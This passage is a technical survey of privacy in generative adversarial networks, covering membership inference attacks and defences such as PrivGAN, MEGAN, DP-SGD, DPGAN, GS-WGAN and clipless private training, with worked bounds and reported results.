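The protection is strong at $\lambda=10$, but on CIFAR-10 the weaker settings still leak a lot. Mukherjee and colleagues also estimated the best result any attacker could get from the discriminator's scores, using the total variation distance, which is 0 if members and non-members have identical scores and 1 if the scores do not overlap. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 0.91 for the ordinary GAN to 0.24 for PrivGAN at $\lambda=10$. If half the records in the pool were members, the best attacker would be right about 96% of the time against the ordinary GAN and 62% against PrivGAN. The simple attack's accuracy of 15.4% therefore understates how much PrivGAN leaks.

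Protection against attacks on the generators improved less. In a test where the attacker has to tell a set of training images from a set of unseen ones, and guessing would be right 50% of the time, accuracy on LFW fell from 77% to 55% at $\lambda=10$. On Fashion-MNIST it fell from 75% to 64%.

Image quality declined as $\lambda$ increased, and some classes became overrepresented. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a classifier on generated images, tested it on real ones, and describe the loss of accuracy as almost negligible for $\lambda$ up to 1 on the two simpler datasets. *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* reports a much larger loss at $\lambda=10$, with accuracy on MNIST falling from 96.9% with an ordinary GAN to 77.5% with PrivGAN. PrivGAN also used twice as many parameters.

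The same researchers proposed a simpler defence called MEGAN, which needs no extra network. A standard generator is trained to push the discriminator's scores for its samples towards 1, whereas MEGAN's is trained to push them towards ½, where the discriminator is least certain. On MNIST, this reduced the attack's accuracy from 59.2% to 12.1%, while classifier accuracy fell only to 94.2%. The researchers produced these figures themselves, and they tested PrivGAN at the setting where its quality is worst.

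Both defences were compared with ordinary GANs, not with the same GANs using spectral normalisation or a gradient penalty, so it is unclear how much protection they add to a Lipschitz constraint. Neither comes with a privacy guarantee. Mukherjee and colleagues say that the effect of $\lambda$ and $N$ on privacy depends on the dataset, and recommend choosing them by attacking the trained model. They also advise against releasing the privacy discriminator, because its ability to trace an image to a generator could help an attacker work out which images that generator was trained on.

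## From a Lipschitz bound to a privacy guarantee

None of the constraints and defences described so far provides differential privacy (DP). A Lipschitz bound can help achieve it, but most methods need a bound on how fast the critic's output changes with its weights, not with its input. Training must also add noise in proportion to that bound.

### The input bound and the weight bound

A linear critic $D(x)=w\cdot x$ has gradient $w$ with respect to its input and gradient $x$, the record itself, with respect to its weights. Holding the length of $w$ at 1 makes the critic 1-Lipschitz in its input but does not limit the weight gradient, which training uses to update the critic.

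Suppose this critic trains with the Wasserstein loss on one photograph at a time. Each step adds the photograph to the weights and subtracts a generated image, both multiplied by the learning rate. An attacker who knows the generated image and sees the weights before and after the step can recover the photograph by subtraction. Rescaling the weights to length 1 afterwards hides only one number, the scale factor.

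Béthune, Masséna and colleagues (2023) point out in *DP-SGD Without Clipping* that research on Lipschitz networks has mostly studied the input bound, to improve robustness or generalisation, whereas privacy depends on the weight bound.

### How DP-SGD uses a bound

The standard way to train a network privately is DP-SGD, which Abadi and others introduced in 2016. (SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the usual training on small random batches.) Each step goes as follows:

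1. Draw a random batch and compute a separate gradient of the loss for each record.
2. Shorten every gradient longer than a chosen norm $C$ to length $C$.
3. Add up the gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry of the sum.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

Adding or removing one record changes the sum in step 3 by at most $C$, so $C$ is the sensitivity. The noise multiplier $\sigma$ sets the strength of the protection. For a single noisy gradient, $\sigma=\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\varepsilon$ is enough for $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy, or about 4.8 at $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$.

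Training uses thousands of noisy gradients, and the privacy loss accumulates. Researchers usually track the total with Rényi DP, a variant of DP in which the privacy losses of successive steps add together. With sensitivity $\Delta$ and noise of standard deviation $s$, the privacy loss of one step is $\alpha\Delta^2/(2s^2)$, where the researcher chooses $\alpha$ at the end to minimise $\varepsilon$. Halving the noise therefore quadruples the privacy loss of a step. Choosing batches at random reduces it, because any given record is absent from most steps.

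In a GAN, only the discriminator needs this treatment, because the generator never uses the data directly.

### A ten-layer critic

A Lipschitz bound on the weights could replace the clipping in step 2. If each of a critic's $L$ layers has a spectral norm of at most 1, Lin and colleagues' bound limits the norm of the gradient with respect to the weights to $\sqrt L\,\|x\|$. A CIFAR-10 image has a norm of at most 55.4, so for a critic with ten fully connected layers the limit is $\sqrt{10}\times55.4\approx175$. Noise scaled to 175 gives a valid guarantee without clipping.

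A typical clipping norm in DP-SGD is 1, so the Lipschitz bound requires 175 times as much noise. This would do no harm if the real gradients were also 175 times longer, but they are usually far below the bound. Chen, Orekondy and Fritz (2020), in *GS-WGAN*, measured gradient norms of 12 ± 10 when training with standard losses. Suppose the critic has a million weights, the batch has 600 records and the noise multiplier is 2.1. The noise then has this length relative to the sum of the gradients:

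| Method | Longest possible sum of typical gradients | Length of the noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping at 1 | 600 | 2,100 | 3.5 |
| Lipschitz bound of 175, gradients of norm 12 | 7,200 | 367,500 | 51 |

Noise can exceed the signal in every step and still average out over many steps. But the number of steps needed grows with the square of the noise-to-signal ratio, so the critic with the Lipschitz bound would need about 200 times as many, and every step weakens the privacy guarantee. Rescaling the images does not help. Dividing every pixel by 55 would reduce the bound to about 3, but in a ReLU network without biases it would shrink the real gradients by the same factor.

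For most real critics, the bound is higher than 175:

- A convolution uses the same weights at many positions. Barczewski and Ramon (2023), in *DP-SGD with weight clipping*, bound the effect by the square root of the filter's area, which is 3 for a 3 by 3 filter. Ten such layers would raise the limit to about 525, even with exact spectral norms of 1.
- Power iteration underestimates the spectral norm. If each layer's true norm were 1.05, the limit for the fully connected critic would rise from 175 to about 270.
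- The usual code normalises a reshaped kernel, which allows a true norm of up to 3 for each 3 by 3 layer. Over ten layers this puts the limit in the millions.

A developer who uses ordinary spectral normalisation and adds noise for a bound of 175 would therefore claim more privacy than the training provides.

### DPGAN and weight clipping

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Network*, built a private GAN, called DPGAN, on the original WGAN. The critic trains as follows:

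1. Draw a random batch of real records and generate a batch of samples.
2. Compute the gradient of the critic's score gap with respect to its weights for each real record.
3. Average the gradients and add Gaussian noise.
4. Update the weights with RMSProp, then clip each one to $[-c,c]$.

After several critic steps, the generator takes one step without noise. Weight clipping limits the critic's slope, as in any WGAN, and here it also limits the gradient that each record can produce, because bounded weights and bounded images give bounded gradients.

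Weight clipping differs from the clipping in DP-SGD, which acts on each record's gradient, not the weights. The two are easy to confuse. For example, *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) describes DPGAN as clipping the discriminator's gradients.

Weight clipping gives a very loose bound on the gradient. Suppose we use the same fully connected critic for 64 by 64 colour images, with four hidden layers of 512 units and $c=0.01$, and its images also have a norm of at most 55.4. The gradient for the last layer's weights equals that layer's input, whose norm can be as large as $55.4\times25\times5.12^3$. The bound for the whole critic is about 187,000, compared with 124 if every layer had a spectral norm of 1. Reducing $c$ to 0.001 lowers the bound to about 19, but it also limits the critic's slope to less than 0.01, so the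 generator receives almost no gradient.

*Differentially Private Generation of Small Images* (Schwabedal, Michel and Riontino, 2020) reports that the DPGAN paper derives a bound on the gradient but does not explain how the noise scales with it. The public code also omits the private algorithm, so readers cannot verify the reported $\varepsilon$ from these materials.

### GS-WGAN and the gradient penalty

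GS-WGAN protects a different quantity, the critic's input slope at generated images, which is the only part of the generator's gradient that contains information about real data. Chen and colleagues therefore clip this slope and add noise to it, and they train the critics without any protection. GS-WGAN is the only method here for which a bound on the input slope is the right bound for privacy.

The training has two stages. In the warm start, the algorithm splits the dataset into 1,000 parts and trains a discriminator on each part for 2,000 iterations, each with its own temporary generator. The private generator then trains for 20,000 iterations:

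1. Pick one of the discriminators at random and update it on its own part of the data, with the WGAN-GP loss.
2. Generate a batch of images and compute the discriminator's slope at each one.
3. Shorten any slope longer than 1 to length 1, and add Gaussian noise to every pixel's entry.
4. Backpropagate each noisy slope through the generator and update its weights.

Changing one training record could reverse the direction of a clipped image gradient of length 1, so the sensitivity is 2. The changed record affects the discriminator's weights, so it can alter the gradient at every image in the batch, whereas in DP-SGD each record contributes only one gradient. For a batch of $B$ images, the Rényi privacy loss of one generator update at order $\alpha$ is $2B\alpha/\sigma^2$ before the reduction for random sampling. GS-WGAN depends on this reduction, which is available because each record belongs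 to only one of the 1,000 discriminators and each generator update uses only one of them.

This method also adds noise to fewer numbers than DP-SGD does. A slope for a 28 by 28 image has 784 entries, while a discriminator can have millions of weights. At the default noise multiplier of 1.07, the noise added to one slope has a length of about 30.

#### Why the penalty does not replace clipping

The ideal WGAN critic has a slope of 1 almost everywhere on the data, so the clipping norm can be set to 1 without tuning. In the experiments, the critic's slopes under the gradient penalty varied much less than gradients under a standard loss, and clipping changed them much less.

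But the penalty cannot provide the bound. DP requires a limit that holds for every possible dataset, including one with a very unusual record. The one-centred penalty is soft, so the slope can exceed 1. If slopes reached 3 while the accounting assumed 1, the privacy loss from those steps would be nine times the recorded amount. Clipping guarantees the limit, and the penalty keeps clipping from discarding much of the signal.

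*DTGAN* (2021) reuses this argument to choose a clipping norm of 1 in a private GAN for tables. The argument applies only to the slope at generated samples. In a linear critic with slope 1, the gradient with respect to the weights has the same norm as the record, so the argument gives no reason to choose 1 when training the discriminator with DP-SGD.

#### Image quality at $\varepsilon=10$

Chen and colleagues compared methods at $\varepsilon=10$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$. They trained a convolutional classifier on generated images and tested it on real ones:

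| Training images | Inception Score, MNIST | FID, MNIST | Accuracy, MNIST | FID, Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 9.80 | 1.0 | 99% | 1.5 | 91% |
| GAN without DP | – | – | 84% | – | 73% |
| GS-WGAN | 9.23 | 61.3 | 80% | 131.3 | 65% |
| GAN with DP-SGD | 4.76 | 179.2 | 63% | 243.8 | 46% |

GS-WGAN came close to the GAN without DP and was far better than the GAN with DP-SGD. Its advantage was smaller across 13 kinds of classifier. Their average accuracy on MNIST was 60% with GS-WGAN, 52% with DP-SGD and 57% with DP-Merf, which uses no discriminator.

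The guarantee covers only the generator. Each MNIST discriminator trains on about 60 images without protection, so the owner must keep all 1,000 discriminators secret. If the owner trained the discriminator with DP-SGD instead, they could publish both networks.

GS-WGAN also suits data that stay on people's own devices. Each device keeps its discriminator and sends out only noisy gradients, so users need not trust the central server. In a test on handwriting from several hundred people, GS-WGAN reached an $\varepsilon$ of 599, which is about 10,000 times lower than an earlier method's but still too high to give meaningful protection.

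### Training without clipping each gradient

Clipping each record's gradient takes extra time and memory, and it also biases the update. Suppose one record's gradient has length 10 and points right, while ten others have length 1 and point left. Without clipping, they sum to zero and the critic does not move. After clipping at 1, the sum is 9 to the left, so the critic moves.

Béthune and colleagues avoid this by calculating the largest possible gradient of each layer in advance. Their method, Clipless DP-SGD, repeats these steps:

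1. Start with a known limit on the input's norm, and calculate the largest signal that can reach each layer.
2. Start with the Lipschitz constant of the loss and work backwards, to find the largest gradient that can reach each layer's output.
3. Combine the two limits to get the sensitivity of each layer's weights.
4. Compute the ordinary average gradient for the batch, and add noise to each layer in proportion to its own sensitivity.
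5. Update the weights and project them back to the allowed set.

Steps 1 to 3 multiply a few numbers per layer and do not depend on the batch, so the method does not need a separate gradient for each record.

The method requires a loss that is Lipschitz in the network's output, inputs of bounded norm, and weights constrained by projection. The Wasserstein loss qualifies because it changes by exactly 1 per unit of score. Spectral normalisation in its usual form does not satisfy the weight requirement, because it backpropagates through the division by the spectral norm, and the Lipschitz constant of that division is generally unknown. A projection instead changes the stored weights after each noisy update. It uses only weights that are already private, so it causes no further privacy loss.

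The limit depends strongly on the constant $K$ allowed for each layer. In the ten-layer example, it is $\sqrt{10}\times K^9\times55.4$, which is about 0.3 for $K=0.5$, 175 for $K=1$ and 90,000 for $K=2$. Béthune and colleagues note that the gradients vanish when $K$ is well below 1, and the noise becomes too large when $K$ is well above 1.

Even at $K=1$, the noise is excessive if the real gradients are much shorter than the limit. Béthune and colleagues therefore favour networks whose layers preserve the length of the gradient, which requires singular values of 1. Miyato and colleagues had argued against this requirement for ordinary GANs, since a discriminator may work better if it ignores some features. When noise is scaled to the worst case, however, a layer that shrinks most of its signal leaves the real gradients small relative to the noise.

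#### Lip-DP-SGD

Barczewski and Ramon's method, Lip-DP-SGD, also replaces gradient clipping with limits on the weights. They use "weight clipping" to mean limiting the norm of each layer's weights, rather than each individual weight as in WGAN. Their algorithm calculates the sensitivity from the current norms instead of the largest norms allowed, so it adds less noise whenever the norms are below their limit. Using the current norms does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the current weights are already private.

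In their derivation, they divide each layer's gradient by the largest input norm in the batch, which itself depends on the records. They show that each record's scaled gradient then has a limit that does not depend on the data, but adding one record can change the scaling of all the others. For example, adding a record with input norm 50 to 100 records with norm 10 shrinks the contributions of those 100 to a fifth of their size, a much larger change than the limit for one record allows. Clipless DP-SGD avoids this problem by fixing the norm limit in advance.

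Barczewski and Ramon report better results than existing methods on a range of popular datasets. Both papers concern supervised learning, so they do not show how well a GAN would train this way. A gradient penalty would also complicate the calculation, because the limit on the score's gradient does not cover the gradient of the penalty.

### Mistakes in early private GANs

Like DPGAN, two other early methods had doubtful guarantees. Schwabedal and colleagues found errors in how these methods limited or hid each record's influence.

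Beaulieu-Jones and others (2017) trained a GAN on blood-pressure records from a clinical trial and clipped the gradient after averaging it over the batch. In a batch of 64 records, clipping each record's gradient at $C$ limits one record's effect on the average to $C/64$, while clipping only the average lets one record change it by up to $2C$, which is 128 times as much. The published results may still be valid, because the researchers used batches of one record, for which the two procedures are the same.

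The other case is dp-GAN, from Zhang, Ji and Wang's *Differentially Private Releasing via Deep Generative Model* (2018). A basic private GAN produced poor images, converged slowly and sometimes diverged, so they clipped groups of weights separately, adjusted the clipping norms during training and started from a model pretrained on public data. But their public code divided the noise by the square root of the batch size. With batches of 64, the noise was eight times too small, which makes the privacy loss at each step 64 times as large before the reduction for sampling. Separate clipping also allowed longer gradients overall, by a factor that Schwabedal and colleagues estimate at about 10. Clipping in groups is valid if the noise is scaled to the combined length of all the groups.

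They then trained a private WGAN-GP on MNIST with each record's gradient clipped correctly. For noise multipliers below 0.9, its Inception Score levelled off at about 7.2, compared with 8.51 without DP. Above 0.9, it fell abruptly to about 3. Larger critics did worse, which is consistent with total noise growing with the number of weights. They also showed that once the clipping norm is below every record's gradient norm, its exact value barely matters with Adam, because Adam rescales the whole update. This weakens one argument for GS-WGAN and Clipless DP-SGD, which is that they avoid a long search for the right clipping norm.

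Values of $\varepsilon$ from different papers can also mean different things. Chen, Kerkouche and Fritz (2023), in *A Unified View of Differentially Private Deep Generative Modeling*, explain that some methods define privacy in terms of adding or removing a record, while others define it in terms of replacing one. Replacing a record amounts to one removal and one addition, so a method with $\varepsilon=5$ under the add-or-remove definition may only have $\varepsilon=10$ under the replacement definition. They also warn that using the dataset's mean and standard deviation to prepare the data uses some of the privacy budget. A developer who omits this step from the total reports an $\varepsilon$ that is too low.

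### Privacy from the samples alone

Some organisations release only generated samples and keep both networks secret. Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2022), in *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*, proved that this gives some DP even without added noise. A GAN that trains on $m$ records and releases $n$ samples satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP with

$$\delta\approx\frac{2\Delta\,\Gamma\,n}{m\,\varepsilon(1-e^{-\varepsilon})},$$

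where $\Delta$ limits the size of the discriminator's scores and $\Gamma$ measures how hard it is to express differences between generators with the discriminators available.

In the proof, replacing one of $m$ training records moves the data distribution by at most $2\Delta/m$, as measured by the discriminator. If the GAN trains well, the generators trained on the original and changed datasets differ by about the same amount. Each released sample leaks a little information about this difference, so the total leakage grows with the number of samples released, $n$.

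This guarantee is too weak to use. With 50,000 training records, $\varepsilon=1$, and both $\Delta$ and $\Gamma$ equal to 1, releasing a single sample gives $\delta\approx6\times10^{-5}$, when $\delta$ should be far below $1/m=2\times10^{-5}$. Releasing 10,000 samples gives $\delta\approx0.63$. Publishing 10,000 of the real records, chosen at random, would give a stronger DP guarantee, with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=0.2$. Lin and colleagues draw this comparison and conclude that a meaningful guarantee needs a method such as DP-SGD. They also prove that the rate of $1/m$ for a single sample is the best possible when $\varepsilon$ is around $1/m$.

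The theorem also requires a discriminator that is Lipschitz in its weights, which spectral normalisation can provide, and assumes that several training errors are negligible. One of these errors is about $40pL/\sqrt k$, where $p$ is the number of weights, $L$ is the Lipschitz constant in the weights and $k$ is the number of training examples drawn, counting repeats. For a million weights, $L=1$ and ten million draws, this error is above 12,000, but it would have to be well below 0.00004 to be negligible here.

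A separate result covers membership inference by an attacker who can draw unlimited samples from the generator but cannot see its weights. If $d$ is the total variation distance between the generated and real distributions, the attack's AUC is at most $\tfrac12+d-\tfrac12d^2$, or about 0.6 when $d=0.1$. This bound approaches 0.5 at a rate of $m^{-1/4}$ as the training set size $m$ grows, so halving its excess over 0.5 takes 16 times as much data. The result depends on an assumption about how training distributes the generator's weights, which Lin and colleagues consider unlikely to hold strictly in practice.

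### Restoring the balance between the networks

GS-WGAN's large advantage over DP-SGD did not last. Bie, Kamath and Zhang (2023), in *Private GANs, Revisited*, argued that earlier researchers had used DP-SGD badly. The noise slows the discriminator's learning but not the generator's, so the discriminator falls behind and stops giving the generator useful feedback. They mainly fixed this by taking more discriminator steps between generator steps. They also used larger batches, which reduce the noise relative to the signal, and varied the number of discriminator steps per generator step during training.

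With these changes, DP-SGD outperformed all other ways of making GANs private on standard image benchmarks. The privacy guarantee is the usual one for DP-SGD and does not depend on the critic's Lipschitz bound.

The remedy reduces the number of generator updates. Only discriminator steps use up the privacy budget, so the budget limits how many a developer can take. If it allows 50,000, taking 50 per generator step leaves only 1,000 generator updates.

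### Attacks on private GANs

In *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025), Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues attacked GANs trained with DP-SGD and compared them with private diffusion models. They began with a theoretical limit on the attacker's advantage, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

The limit uses the weight bound. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the discriminator's score with respect to its weights, $C$ the clipping norm, and $\sum\alpha_t$ the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Removing one of $m$ records then changes the loss on any example by at most

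$$\beta=\frac{2LC}{m}\sum_t\alpha_t$$

on average over the training randomness. The attacker's advantage is at most $2QL_s\beta$, where $L_s$ relates a change in the loss to a change in the score, and $Q$ is the highest density of the scores. With $L=175$, $C=1$, learning rates that sum to 1 and 50,000 records, $\beta$ is 0.007. If $L_s=10$ and $Q=1$, the advantage is at most 0.14.

The corresponding upper limit for diffusion models is much higher, because their loss gives large weights to images with little noise and they usually train for more steps. This does not prove that diffusion models leak more, since either kind of model may leak far less than its limit.

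The proof also has a gap. It compares two training runs with the same batches and the same noise, and treats their updates as identical whenever the batch does not contain the differing record. But once that record has appeared, the two discriminators have different weights and so compute different gradients for every later batch. The limit needs a further assumption that these differences do not grow. It also does not depend on the amount of DP noise, so it cannot explain how the attacks weaken as $\varepsilon$ falls.

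The experiments used MNIST and the GAN design of Bie and colleagues. One version took a fixed number of discriminator steps per generator step, and the other adjusted the number according to how well the discriminator recognised generated images. Sebag and colleagues trained 20 imitation models on separate data, trained an attack on their scores, and applied it to the real target. This table shows the attack's AUC and the images' FID:

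| $\varepsilon$ | AUC, fixed steps | AUC, adaptive steps | AUC, diffusion | FID, fixed steps | FID, adaptive steps | FID, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | 0.74 | – | 0.75 | 5.1 | – | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 39.7 | 18.6 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 101.8 | 34.1 | 30.2 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 183.2 | 73.2 | 72.9 |

For the GANs, even $\varepsilon=10$ brought the attack close to chance, although a guarantee at that level rules out very little. Stronger guarantees mainly made the images worse. Adaptive steps cut the FID by more than half at every $\varepsilon$ without making the attack more successful, although better images usually come with more leakage. At $\varepsilon=10$, both versions had a lower FID than GS-WGAN's 61.3 on the same dataset, though the two papers may compute the score differently.

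Sebag and colleagues conclude that GANs resist these attacks better than diffusion models. However, they attacked the diffusion models with LiRA, which judges each image against its own expected losses, and the GANs with the discriminator's raw score. Part of the difference could therefore come from the weaker attack on the GANs. Without DP, the two kinds of model were almost equally easy to attack, with AUCs of 0.74 and 0.75.

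The study also does not report the TPR at a very low FPR, so its results give little information about the few most exposed records. The closest figure is for the fixed-step GAN at $\varepsilon=1$, where the attack identified 5% of members and wrongly flagged 3% of non-members. Under DP at that level, an attacker can identify at most about 8% of members at the same FPR.
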